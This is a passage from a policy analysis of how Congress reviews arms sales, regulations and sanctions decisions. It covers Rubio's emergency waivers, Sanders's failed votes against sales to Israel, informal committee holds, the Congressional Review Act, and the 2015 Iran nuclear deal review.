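| December 8, 2023 | Israel | Tank rounds | $106.5 million | War with Hamas |
| December 29, 2023 | Israel | Artillery shells, fuzes and charges | $147.5 million | War with Hamas |
| April 2024 | Ukraine | Support for Hawk air defense missiles | $138 million | Russian invasion |
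| May 10, 2024 | Ukraine | Three rocket launchers | $30 million | Russian invasion |
| February 28, 2025 | Israel | Bulldozers, heavy bombs and guidance kits | Nearly $3 billion | Conflict in Gaza |
| March 6, 2026 | Israel | Bombs, including 12,000 of 1,000 pounds | At least $151.8 million | War with Iran |
| March 19, 2026 | UAE, Kuwait, Jordan | Radars, air-to-air missiles, anti-drone defenses | Over $20 billion | War with Iran |
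| May 1, 2026 | Israel, Qatar, Kuwait, UAE, Bahrain | Air defense interceptors, guided rockets | $25.8 billion | War with Iran |

Blinken's five waivers totaled less than $600 million, and most covered ammunition or support for weapons that Ukraine and Israel were already using in a war. Even so, they annoyed some members of Congress. The second Israeli waiver was for shells that UPI's *White House announces $147M emergency arms sale to Israel* (2023) valued at $147.5 million. At the time, PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) still described such decisions as rare.

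The February 2025 waiver was much larger and included 35,529 bombs of 2,000 pounds each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Rubio Bypasses Congress on Israel Arms Sale*. The Biden administration had paused the transfer of bombs of that size because it feared mass casualties. Lawmakers might have contested such a sale during a review, but the waiver removed the waiting period.

In 2026 Rubio waived the review window for about $46 billion of sales in eight weeks, nearly six times the value of Pompeo's package. The public did not immediately learn how large the May sales were. Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026) reported the sum the State Department had announced, which included $4.01 billion for Qatar's Patriot air defenses. Six days later Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Approves $25.8 Billion in Weapons Push for Mideast Nations* (2026)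 put the total at three times that sum and added Bahrain as a buyer. Congress had received notice of the deals, but a review window also gives the public a chance to object, which people could not do for sales they had not heard about.

The best argument for the 2026 waivers is that Gulf states hosting American forces needed interceptors quickly. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February 28, and those states were facing strikes. Even the waivers' main critic, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supported the partners' ability to defend themselves, though he condemned the decision to bypass Congress (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls out Trump Admin*, 2026).

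The case is weaker for May. A fragile ceasefire had been in place for more than three weeks. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Calls Out Trump Admin for Abusing Emergency Authorities to Bypass Congress*, Meeks objected that only one of the sales contained anything ready for immediate export, and that the committees had not received the usual confidential preview of several of the largest. Meeks is a political opponent of the administration, but his claim about exports resembles what the Inspector General found in 2019. The administration could answer that signing sooner gets a buyer an earlier place in the production queue. That may be true, but it would apply to almost any arms sale.

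Rubio has not waived congressional review for every sale. In September 2026 the administration approved a sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia. The sale still had to go through review, according to *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* (Morganbesser, 2026). But the power to waive review helps the executive even when it goes unused. The same month, Meeks refused to clear a $2.8 billion sale of bombs to Israel. According to *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (Lee, 2026), his objection would probably not affect the sale, because Rubio could declare another emergency.

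### Who can question an emergency

No court appears to have ruled on whether any of these emergencies was genuine. A challenger would struggle, because the Act gives judges no definition to apply and courts are reluctant to second-guess a president on foreign policy. The Inspector General, who had access to the department's files and staff, declined to judge whether they were genuine for much the same reason.

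Congress has not ruled on an emergency declaration either. Both chambers voted to prohibit sales in 2019, but section 36 gives them no separate vote on whether the emergency exists. The National Emergencies Act does provide such a vote for general national emergencies, through a fast procedure for a joint resolution ending the emergency. The president can veto that resolution too. Under section 36, members who doubt an emergency can only try to block the sale, so a senator who favors the sale but objects to skipping the review cannot vote against the declaration alone.

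Any new review window would probably need an emergency clause, since some decisions cannot wait a month. Congress could limit the clause by value, as it did in Section 614. It could also limit waivers to goods that are ready to ship, which would have excluded most of the 2019 package and, if Meeks is right, nearly all of the May 2026 sales.

### Forced votes on Israel

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, has repeatedly used the Senate's discharge procedure to try to block arms sales to Israel, and has lost every vote. The tallies below cover the votes from November 2024 to April 2026.

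| Date | Weapons | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2024 | Tank rounds | 18 | 79 |
| November 20, 2024 | Mortar rounds | 19 | 78 |
| November 20, 2024 | Guidance kits for bombs | 17 | 80 |
| April 3, 2025 | Heavy bombs | 15 | 82 |
| April 3, 2025 | Bombs and guidance kits | 15 | 83 |
| July 30, 2025 | Bombs and guidance kits | 24 | 73 |
| July 30, 2025 | Assault rifles | 27 | 70 |
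| April 15, 2026 | Bulldozers | 40 | 59 |
| April 15, 2026 | 1,000-pound bombs | 36 | 63 |

These were all votes on whether to discharge a resolution from committee, and the Senate never went on to debate a resolution itself. House members have no equivalent record because they cannot force such a vote.

Rubio had waived the review window for the bulldozers in February 2025 and for the bombs in March 2026, but Sanders still got votes on both sales in April 2026. The Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval of the Proposed Foreign Military Sale* (2026) shows him invoking section 36 to discharge the resolution on the bombs almost six weeks after the waiver. So a secretary of state can waive the delay but cannot prevent a Senate vote. A successful resolution could still have stopped delivery of any goods that Israel had not yet received.

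All 40 votes to block the bulldozer sale came from the Democratic caucus, which had 47 members in 2026. Even a united caucus would have needed four Republicans to pass a resolution and 20 to override a veto. Roll Call's *Sanders’ effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026) put the number of joint resolutions of disapproval at 127, up from 102 in May 2022.

The closest vote on Israel in 2026 concerned a request for information rather than an arms sale. On September 29 the Senate voted 47 to 51 against discharging S.Res. 852, which requested information on Israel's human rights practices, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Every member of the Democratic caucus except John Fetterman supported discharging it, as did one Republican, Rand Paul. The motion would have passed if three senators had changed sides. The resolution relied on section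 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets one chamber demand a report on its own. This power is narrower than a power to block a sale, but the president cannot veto its use. If the State Department does not reply within 30 days, the law suspends security assistance to the country until it does.

### What a losing vote achieves

A forced vote makes senators take a position they might prefer to avoid, and many then explain it. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, voted against both resolutions in April 2026 and said his votes did not endorse the Israeli government's actions, as CP24's *US Senate rejects effort to halt arms sales to Israel* (2026) reported. Five months later he voted for the human rights request. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat whom Roll Call described as typically moderate, said he would not abandon Israel but that supporting a partner did not rule out tough questions. Voters,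 the administration and the Israeli government could all read these explanations, whereas an informal hold often stays within a committee.

Repeated votes on similar resolutions also show how far a party has moved, which would be much harder to know without them. Support for Sanders's resolutions fell from at most 19 votes in November 2024 to 15 in April 2025, then rose to 27 that July and 40 in April 2026. Events outside the Senate contributed to the rise. The fighting in Gaza continued, and by April 2026 Israel and the United States were also at war with Iran, which several Democrats gave as a reason for their votes. Separate votes also show how opposition varies by item, as four more senators opposed the bulldozers than opposed the bombs on the same day.

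After the July 2025 votes, Sanders said he looked forward to Republican support for the movement, according to Johnson in *Most Senate Dems Vote Against Israel Arms Sales With Some Shameful Holdouts*, but he still had none nine months later.

There is less evidence of pressure on the buyer. Saudi Arabia gave up its Stingers in 1986, but Israel has made no comparable visible concession in response to Sanders's votes, and it had little reason to because the sales were never in danger. Israel may still worry about a future Senate or president, since it buys arms over decades and 40 of the 47 senators in one caucus opposed a sale.

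Critics argue that the votes do harm even when they fail. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said that refusing the weapons would suggest that the United States was ready to abandon an ally, would leave Israel exposed to further Iranian attack and would damage America's reputation for reliability. *The Dam Breaks*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, reproduces an account in which Risch also accused the Democratic caucus of trying to help Iran. Other Republicans said the vote could hurt the war effort.

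The part of this argument about leaving Israel exposed applies only to a resolution that passes. A resolution that everyone expects to fail withholds nothing from Israel, so any damage has to come from the signal it sends. Iran could have taken some comfort from 40 votes against a sale to its enemy, but it could also see that 59 senators had refused even to take up the resolution, during an unpopular war.

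When opponents of the sales lose a vote heavily, the defeat can look like approval, and it gives the executive a vote to cite where it would otherwise have had only the Senate's silence. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that a vote to approve the sales would seem like "a message of approval" for the war with Iran (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, *Sen. Markey Statement on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval*, 2026). By that reasoning, the votes of 2024 and early 2025, in which about 80 senators sided with the sales, may have strengthened the administrations that Sanders was trying to restrain.

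The tallies may also overstate how many senators would block a sale. Some of the 40 who voted against the bulldozers might switch sides if their side were close to winning, as eight senators did over the Saudi missiles in 1986.

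## Informal holds on arms sales

Much of Congress's influence over arms sales comes before the review window opens. The State Department shows large proposed sales to a few senior lawmakers in confidence, and if one of them objects, it usually waits. Such an objection, called an informal hold, kept fighter jets from Turkey for about a year, although only 13 senators later voted against the sale. But no law requires the department to wait, and it went ahead despite holds at least four times in 2025 and 2026.

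### The confidential preview

The practice began on February 18, 1976, when Lieutenant General H.M. Fish, who ran the Defense Department's arms sales agency, wrote to Senator Hubert Humphrey and committed the department to giving Congress preliminary, classified notice of sales. The Arms Export Control Act became law a few months later, and the preview has continued alongside it.

The State Department introduced the current informal process, tiered review, in 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department now tells the foreign affairs committees about a sale 20 to 40 calendar days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Including the formal window of 15 or 30 days, an unopposed sale is before Congress for roughly 35 to 70 days. The committees hear of commercial sales even earlier because the department forwards companies' license applications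 as soon as it receives them, which it doesn't do for government sales.

The four people who matter most at this stage are the chair and ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and their counterparts on House Foreign Affairs. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), by a former State Department lawyer, describes how their staff ask for classified briefings, check who will use the weapons and question the strategic case for the sale. Most other members see the details only when the formal notice arrives.

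Any of the four can place a hold by telling the department that he or she won't clear the sale. This requires no vote or support from the rest of the committee. The department can then answer questions, offer assurances or change the package. The Hill's *Meeks says he will greenlight arms sale to Israel* reports that the department generally withholds the formal notice until the lawmaker is satisfied.

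Tina Kaidanow, then acting assistant secretary of state responsible for arms sales, told a House subcommittee in June 2017 that confidentiality protects the relationship with the buyer while Congress and the executive branch work through their concerns. If they agree to drop or shrink a sale at this stage, the buyer may avoid a public refusal.

### The legal standing of a hold

According to a 2020 review by the State Department Office of Inspector General, the department "generally will not formally notify an arms transfer" when a member of Congress has placed a hold, but it "is not precluded from proceeding". The department therefore honors holds by custom rather than legal obligation. The custom has no time limit, so a hold can last for years, but it also cannot be enforced. If the department sends the formal notice anyway, the review window opens as usual, and Khawam notes that Congress's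 only remedy under the Act is then a joint resolution of disapproval.

Congress would struggle to make holds binding. A law letting one committee leader stop a sale would be a legislative veto held by one person, and *Chadha* ruled out even a veto by a whole chamber. Congress could probably require the preview itself, since a duty to report and then wait is lawful. Khawam argues that writing the whole arrangement into law would likely be counterproductive, because it works by being voluntary and confidential. That argument was stronger when administrations usually honored holds.

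### Pakistan, the Gulf and Turkey

In February 2016 the Obama administration notified Congress of a sale of eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan for about $700 million. Bob Corker, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, let the notice proceed but placed a hold on the American military aid that would have covered part of the price. He did so because he believed Pakistan was sheltering militants who attacked American troops in Afghanistan.

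Opponents also tried to block the sale formally, but on March 10 they lost a vote to discharge a resolution against it. The review window therefore did not stop the sale, but Corker's objection remained. On May 5 a State Department spokesperson cited the objections in Congress and said the United States had told Pakistan to use its own money. The offer expired later that month without Pakistan accepting it. Pakistan could still have bought the aircraft at full price, which suggests that the subsidy was very important to the deal.

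Corker's next hold was much broader and achieved less. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar. On June 26 Corker told Secretary of State Rex Tillerson that he would not clear further sales of lethal weapons to members of the Gulf Cooperation Council until he could see a path to a settlement. The council's six members include Qatar and three of the four countries that had cut ties with it. Corker lifted the hold in February 2018 without a path to a settlement, and the dispute went on until January 2021. The hold was poorly targeted, since it covered Kuwait, which was trying to mediate, as well as the governments that had started the boycott.

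A separate hold on bombs for the Gulf had a narrower purpose. Lawmakers from both parties froze further arms exports from 2017, as reports of civilian deaths in Yemen spread, and kept the freeze in place throughout 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. It ended only when Pompeo declared an emergency in May 2019. The freeze kept some weapons out of the coalition's air campaign for more than a year, which no resolution of disapproval had managed, though it did not end the campaign.

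Turkey's case took the longest. In October 2021, Turkey asked to buy 40 new F-16s and about 80 kits to upgrade older ones. The State Department sent the committees its informal notice in January 2023. Robert Menendez, the New Jersey Democrat who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to clear the sale. He objected to Turkey's human rights record and its conduct toward Greece, and Turkey was also delaying Sweden's entry into NATO.

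Menendez gave up the chair in September 2023 after federal prosecutors charged him with bribery. His successor, Ben Cardin of Maryland, made his approval conditional on Turkey ratifying Sweden's NATO membership. Turkey's parliament did so on January 23, 2024, and three days later the State Department formally notified Congress of the $23 billion sale. In February the Senate rejected a resolution to block it by 79 votes to 13.

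The hold on Turkey probably helped Sweden join NATO, but it is hard to say how much because the Biden administration and other NATO governments were also pressing Turkey. The hold achieved much less on human rights. Cardin could get a parliamentary vote in exchange for the jets because the demand was specific and Turkey could meet it in a day. Better treatment of journalists and opposition politicians would have taken years and threatened the government's grip on power.

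### Why a hold can work where a vote fails

After a formal notice, an arms sale goes ahead unless Congress blocks it. A hold during tiered review reverses that default, and the sale waits until the objecting lawmaker relents or the administration overrules them. One well-placed lawmaker can therefore stall a sale that opponents would otherwise need two-thirds of each chamber to block.

An informal hold also comes early, before the two governments have signed a contract, when officials can still change the quantities, financing or conditions. The Stimson Center, a Washington research group, describes holds as one of the few practical tools Congress has to intervene in a sale, partly because lawmakers can ask for changes without the diplomatic damage of a public rebuke, such as the one that angered Jordan's King Hussein in 1985.

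Privacy also helps the lawmaker. Voting against arms for an ally can be politically damaging at home, and many senators who have doubts about a sale still vote for it. A ranking member who objects privately can ask for assurances without publicly opposing the ally, and can later drop the objection without having to explain a change of vote.

The administration has its own reasons to cooperate. The Foreign Relations Committee handles treaties and the president's nominees for ambassador and senior State Department posts, and both committees write legislation that governs the department. A chair whom the department has ignored on one sale can obstruct its other business. Khawam adds that the executive fears stricter laws. After the 2019 emergency, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency waiver.

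These incentives are weaker when the president's party controls both committees and their chairs support the sale. Ranking minority members can't schedule hearings or move bills, so an administration has less to lose by ignoring them.

### Notices sent over Meeks's holds

Representative Gregory Meeks of New York, the ranking Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, temporarily held up some arms sales to Israel during the war in Gaza while he sought information or assurances, according to Jewish Insider's *Meeks says Trump WH sidestepped congressional review on arms sale to Israel* (2026). One was a sale of F-15 fighters worth about $18 billion, which he cleared in June 2024 after several months. The Biden administration waited for him to clear it, but the second Trump administration has been much less willing to wait.

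| Formal notice | Buyer | Main items | Value | What Meeks had raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2025 | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits, Hellfire missiles, artillery shells | $8.4 billion | Harm to civilians in Gaza |
| May 2025 | UAE | Helicopters, fighter parts | Over $1.4 billion | The UAE's role in Sudan's civil war |
| January 2026 | Israel | Apache helicopters, light vehicles | $6.67 billion | Questions to the State Department |
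| June 2026 | Turkey | Military equipment | Over $700 million | Turkey's Russian air defense system |

None of these notices needed an emergency declaration. When an administration goes ahead over a hold, it ends only the preview, so the formal window still follows and senators can still force a vote. Rubio's emergency waiver for Israel in February 2025 skipped both the preview and the formal window, VOA reported.

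Meeks said the February 7 notice had bypassed Congress. Bowman, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies who supported the sales, replied in *Administration acts to arm Israel* that the administration had done the opposite, since it had submitted the sales to Congress and was waiting out the legal period. Bowman is right about the law, but Meeks lost nearly all his influence when the notice went out, because House members can't force a vote as senators can.

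Bowman also defends how the department handled this first case. Bowman says the commercial part of the package had been in review since October and the three government sales for more than 20 days. Both Republican chairs supported the package. Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, had lifted her own hold, and officials had answered Meeks's questions and offered him briefings. On those facts, the department had consulted Meeks and then disagreed with him, which the custom has always allowed.

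That defense fits the later cases less well. A congressional aide said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Officials Bypass Congress to Push Billions in Weapons Aid to Israel* that the January 2026 sales had been in informal review since early fall and that Rep. Gregory Meeks's requests for information had gone unanswered. Meeks said he got one hour's warning. On the Turkish sale, his office said in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Issues Statement* (2026) that the department gave no written reason, claimed no emergency and for months made no good-faith effort to brief him, although the equipment would not arrive for years. The department might describe its efforts differently, but if these accounts are accurate, it was no longer using the preview to settle concerns.

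Even so, the holds may have delayed the administration somewhat. The January package waited about four months, longer than the 20 to 40 days of tiered review, although the department may have had other reasons for waiting.

A hold can still last for weeks. Meeks placed a hold on a $2.8 billion bomb sale to Israel in September 2026 because, he said, the administration had not given enough assurance that Israel would use the 40,000 2,000-pound bombs lawfully and protect civilians in Gaza and Lebanon (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Places Hold on Trump Administration’s $2.8 Billion Bomb Sale to Israel*, 2026). Shaheen had been blocking the same sale since July and was still withholding her consent on September 18, according to *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel* (Everett and Mueller, 2026).

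Meeks placed all four holds in the table. The administration may be more careful with Shaheen, because the Senate confirms its nominees and a minority there can delay them. One sale is weak evidence for that, and Rubio could end both holds on the bombs at any time.

### The case against holds

Bowman mainly objects that one member can stop a sale to an ally before the rest of Congress has seen it. By then the executive branch has already approved the sale, and most of Congress may support it. The Senate vote on Turkey's F-16s supports this somewhat, since only 13 senators opposed the sale, but Sweden's NATO membership had been settled by then, and more might have opposed the sale a year earlier. Bowman would keep tiered review for questions and changes but would not let one or two members use it to block a sale indefinitely.

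The demand also need not concern the weapons. Corker held up sales to six countries to try to settle a diplomatic quarrel among some of them. Cardin's condition had more to do with Sweden than with how Turkey would use its jets. Some people will consider these good uses of leverage, and Sweden's entry into NATO was a substantial result. But a lawmaker with a worse cause would have the same power, and colleagues could do little about it.

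The lack of a public record makes that power easier to abuse, and Menendez is the clearest example. In July 2024 a jury convicted him of taking bribes and acting as an agent of Egypt. Prosecutors said he had promised to use his influence over arms sales and military aid to benefit Egypt. Reporters and colleagues have much less chance of noticing when a senator quietly clears a sale for money than when a senator sells a floor vote, which is cast in public.

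Secrecy also makes ordinary holds hard to track. Everett and Mueller date Shaheen's hold on the Israeli bombs to July, but Lee reported that the administration did not informally notify lawmakers of the sale until September 15. The committees may have received more than one notice, or the two reports may use different definitions, and the public has no official list to check.

The last weakness is that a hold works only while the executive honors it. This partly answers Bowman, since a president who thinks a lawmaker is abusing the custom can send the notice and let Congress vote. It is a more serious problem for anyone relying on holds as a check, because they do much less to restrain an administration willing to ignore the committees than one that values good relations with them.

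### Missing figures and proposed changes

There is no public count of informal holds or public figure for their average length. The best available number comes from one dispute, in which the Inspector General found that members had been holding 15 of the 22 transfers in Pompeo's emergency package. Nobody outside the government can therefore say what share of sales lawmakers hold, how often they win changes, or how many sales the department quietly drops.

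The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Military Sales TIGER Task Force* (2024) comes closest to measuring the delay. This bipartisan group of eight members found that congressional review ends quickly for most sales and significantly delays a small number, but it did not separate holds from the rest of the process. Ending holds would not have sped up delivery of Taiwan's 19 outstanding purchases, worth $22 billion, which the group noted had already passed Congress. It blamed part of that backlog on manufacturing problems.

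The task force recommended raising the dollar thresholds to match inflation since fiscal year 2003. The threshold for major defense equipment would rise from $14 million to $23 million for most buyers and from $25 million to $42 million for close allies. In 2023, the higher thresholds would have removed the waiting period for 14 of 123 sales, most of them to NATO partners.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up arms sales. *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3613 that July by a party-line vote of 27 to 23. The bill would raise the thresholds for notifying Congress of arms sales to the levels the administration had requested. The committee later approved the PORCUPINE Act, which the Senate had already passed. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the act would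 shorten the formal review window for sales to Taiwan to 15 days and raise the notification thresholds for those sales.

The higher thresholds in these bills would shrink tiered review without abolishing it or writing it into law. The Stimson Center warns that many sales would no longer go through the preview, so lawmakers could not place holds on them, and that officials could split a controversial sale into pieces too small to report. The multibillion-dollar packages that Meeks and Shaheen have held would still qualify if officials did not split them. The greater risk is with bomb components and other items that the department can approve in small lots, as it did for Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

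The Arms Sale Oversight Act, by contrast, would change the House's procedure for resolutions of disapproval (Congress Docket, 2025). That might give members like Meeks more recourse when the department ignores a hold. Its sponsors introduced it on December 3, 2025, and the House referred it the same day to the Foreign Affairs and Rules committees, where it remains.

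## Review windows for regulations, the Iran nuclear deal and Russia sanctions

Congress has cancelled 43 federal regulations through a review window that relies on a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The window for arms sales uses the same kind of resolution, as do two later windows, for nuclear agreements with Iran and for relief from Russia sanctions. Congress has blocked nothing through these three, although a majority of senators opposed the president in the main test of each of the later two. Something other than the type of resolution must explain why Congress has succeeded only with regulations.

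### How Congress cancels a regulation

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires a federal agency to send each new rule to both chambers before the rule can take effect. The agency must also send it to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Members then have 60 days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, not counting long adjournments. The Senate has its own clock of 60 session days, during which it can use a fast procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) sets out the steps:

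1. Once 20 calendar days have passed since the rule arrived, 30 senators can take a resolution away from its committee by signing a petition.
2. Any senator can then move to take up the resolution, and nobody can debate that motion.
3. Debate on the resolution lasts ten hours at most. Senators can't amend it or filibuster it, and a simple majority passes it.

Under the Congressional Review Act, 30 senators can petition to move a resolution out of committee. This makes the procedure easier to use than the one for arms sales, where discharge takes a majority vote. Forty senators backed Bernie Sanders's bulldozer resolution in April 2026, so they could have got it out of committee under the Act's rules, though the Senate could still have refused to take it up.

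The procedure can also move very fast, because the 20 days run from the rule's arrival and may be over before anyone introduces a resolution. The Senate log reproduced by LegiPlex shows that S.J.Res. 55 was introduced on May 19, 2025. Two days later, senators discharged it by petition and passed it 51 to 46. The House, which has no fast procedure, then left it at the desk, where supporters can't force a vote.

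The 60-day window lasts longer than 60 calendar days because the Senate counts only days on which it is in session. When Congress adjourned in early January 2025, rules issued as far back as August 16, 2024 were still within the window, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). If Congress adjourns before a rule's 60 days are up, the period starts again in the next session. A rule from a president's last months can therefore come before a new Congress and a new president.

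Most rules can take effect without waiting for congressional review, but major rules, such as those with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year, must wait 60 days. Disapproval is retroactive, so the law treats a cancelled rule "as though such rule had never taken effect". The agency also can't issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorizes it.

### Who signed the 43 resolutions

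The table counts the cancellations in GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, which lists every one since 1996. The total matches the Congressional Research Service's count as of October 1, 2026.

| Year | Rules cancelled | President who signed | President when agencies issued the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | George W. Bush | Clinton |
| 2017 | 15 | Trump | Obama (14), Trump (1) |
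| 2018 | 1 | Trump | Obama |
| 2021 | 3 | Biden | Trump |
| 2025 | 22 | Trump | Biden |
| 2026 | 1 | Trump | Biden |

Forty-one of the 43 cancellations came in the first year of a president who had replaced one from the other party. Only one cancelled rule had been issued during the sitting president's own term. It was a July 2017 rule on arbitration from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent agency that an Obama appointee still ran.

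Each time a president has vetoed a resolution under the Congressional Review Act, he was protecting a rule from his own administration. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* counts 17 such vetoes, five by Obama, one by Trump and 11 by Biden in 2023 and 2024. Democrats controlled the Senate in those two years, but Republicans used the Act's fast procedure to pass resolutions there with help from a few Democrats. Congress overrode none of Biden's vetoes.

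Congress does not always cancel a previous president's late rules, however, even when the new president is willing. Obama succeeded George W. Bush in 2009 with Democratic majorities in both chambers, and Congress cancelled none of Bush's late rules.

New presidents have good reason to want these resolutions. An agency can repeal its own rule without Congress, but it usually has to propose the repeal, take public comments and defend the result in court. A resolution can take days, courts can barely review it, and it makes the rule hard for a later president to bring back. So the Act mostly lets a new president and a friendly Congress overturn the rules of an administration that has left office, and it has done very little to restrain a sitting president.

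The review window for regulations affects when presidents act. The Biden administration finished its most important rules, including limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants, early in 2024, before the carry-over period began. Congress therefore had mostly minor rules to cancel in 2025, one of which restricted motor vehicles in a single national recreation area. Agencies issued more than 100 major rules during the carry-over period, not counting those issued under court-approved settlements, and Congress cancelled two of them, by *The Regulatory Review*'s count.

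That count comes from an article co-written by Richard Revesz, who ran the White House office that managed the timing, and it credits the office with the result. Limited Senate time may also have helped, since each resolution can take up to ten hours of debate. But agencies can't always choose their timing. In the article's example, advocacy groups had sued to force agencies to finish five rules, and the resulting deadlines fell inside the carry-over period. Congress cancelled all five, and the ban on similar rules now makes them harder to replace.

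The scope of that ban is still unsettled. In 2017 Congress cancelled a broad privacy order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that included a section on reporting data breaches. In 2024 the commission adopted a new order on data breaches alone. A federal appeals court upheld it in August 2025, in the first ruling on what "substantially the same" means. The majority compared the two orders as wholes and found them different in scope. It added that the new order differed from the old section on data breaches, for example by exempting some good-faith access to customer data.

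The dissenting judge would have compared only the matching parts. By that test, the changes were trivial, and the ruling showed agencies how to revive a cancelled rule with small edits. Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, notes that the commission has since won a pause to reconsider the 2024 order, so the ruling may not survive.

### What counts as a rule

In 2025 Congress also used the Act against decisions that agencies had never treated as rules. It did so in two ways.

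If an agency doesn't submit an action to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, members can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether it is a rule. If GAO says yes, the Senate treats publication of that answer in the Congressional Record as the start of the review window, even though the Act says the window opens when Congress receives the rule. Congress used this route in 2018 to cancel a 2013 bulletin on car loans, and again in 2025 against six plans for federal land, which The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* dates from April 2022 to January 2025. The Interior Department argued that neither it nor the courts had ever considered land plans to be rules, but GAO concluded that they were.

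The other way went against GAO's advice. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle standards than the federal government's if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. Biden's EPA had granted three, covering zero-emission trucks, zero-emission cars and pollution from heavy engines. It didn't submit them to Congress, and GAO had agreed in 2023 that such waivers were not rules. In February 2025 Trump's EPA submitted all three. GAO repeated its view, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its procedures, agreed.

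The majority leader, John Thune, got around this by asking senators to decide the question. On May 21, during debate on S.J.Res. 55, he raised a point of order, which is normally a claim that the chamber is breaking its own rules. He argued that three clauses of the Act conflicted, and the Senate voted 51 to 46 to allow points of order under it. By the same margin, it then allowed the fast procedure for resolutions that meet the Act's own requirements and for resolutions against actions that GAO has called rules. GAO had said the waivers were not rules, so the resolutions against them presumably qualified because the EPA had submitted the waivers. Congress passed all three resolutions, and Trump signed them on June 12.

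Revesz and his co-authors say this violates the Act. They argue that nothing obvious stops the GAO route from reaching decisions as far back as 1996, and that it casts doubt on every land plan that agencies never submitted and on the oil and gas leases that depend on those plans. They also think the vote weakened the filibuster, and they warn that the GAO route may encourage future administrations, including Democratic ones, to look for old decisions to cancel.

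Republican supporters have mostly defended the resolutions on their merits. Senator Steve Daines of Montana said that cancelling a land plan in his state would protect American energy dominance and national security, according to The Daily Signal. There is also a procedural defense. The Act defines a rule very broadly, and an agency could otherwise avoid review by not submitting its decisions. The Act does not give GAO or the parliamentarian the last word, and the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures.

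That defense is fairly strong for the land plans, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, judged them to be rules. It is much weaker for the waivers. GAO twice concluded that they were not rules, and the Act excludes rules that apply only to a particular party, as a waiver for one state arguably does. California and other states have sued on constitutional grounds, and the court had not ruled by February 2026.

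The wider definition has lasted so far. *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (Brugger, 2026) found no sign in February that the effort was slowing. In April Congress cancelled a January 2023 order that had closed federal land in northeastern Minnesota to new mining leases. The Senate's schedule for December 2 included a resolution against an EPA decision on California's standards for ships at berth, according to Newsroom America.

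### The Iran nuclear deal, 2015

In July 2015 the United States and five other powers agreed to lift many sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear program. Two months earlier Congress had passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate approved 98 to 1. The law requires the president to submit any such agreement to Congress within five days and to withhold relief from sanctions imposed by statute during the review. The review normally lasts 30 days, but the law allowed 60 for a deal submitted that summer. President Obama submitted this one on July 19, as American Courant recounts.

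The 60-day window was twice as long as the longest window for an arms sale, and it gave opponents plenty of time to organize. In September the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, brought a resolution of disapproval to the Senate floor. On September 10, a motion to end debate on it got 58 of the 60 votes it needed, including four from Democrats, with 42 against. Two more attempts failed the following week, and the review period ended without a final vote.

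The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains that the Iran act provides no special procedure for a resolution of disapproval, so the Senate's ordinary rules apply, including the filibuster. Under the procedure for arms sales or regulations, 58 votes would have been more than enough to pass the resolution.

The House never voted on disapproval either. House Republicans argued that the 60 days had not begun, because Obama had not handed over side agreements between Iran and international inspectors. They instead held a vote on approving the deal. The House rejected approval by 269 to 162, but the vote had no legal effect.

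A final vote in the Senate would probably not have stopped the deal. Obama would have vetoed the resolution, and 58 votes is nine short of the 67 needed for an override in a full Senate. The filibuster mainly spared him from vetoing a resolution that majorities in both chambers supported. Reagan had to give up the Stinger missiles in 1986 to survive an override vote. Obama never faced one, and with 42 senators behind him, he might not have needed to concede anything if he had.

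The deal lasted less than three years after that. President Trump left it in 2018 without needing a resolution from Congress. By November 5 of that year, the Treasury had fully restored the sanctions, according to Legis1.

### Sanctions relief for Rusal, 2019

In 2017 Congress created a review window for Russia sanctions, partly because members feared that Trump would lift them. Under the U.S. Code's *Countering Russian Influence in Europe and Eurasia* (2023), the president must report to Congress and wait 30 calendar days before ending the covered sanctions, waiving them for a particular person or company, or issuing a license that significantly changes policy toward Russia.

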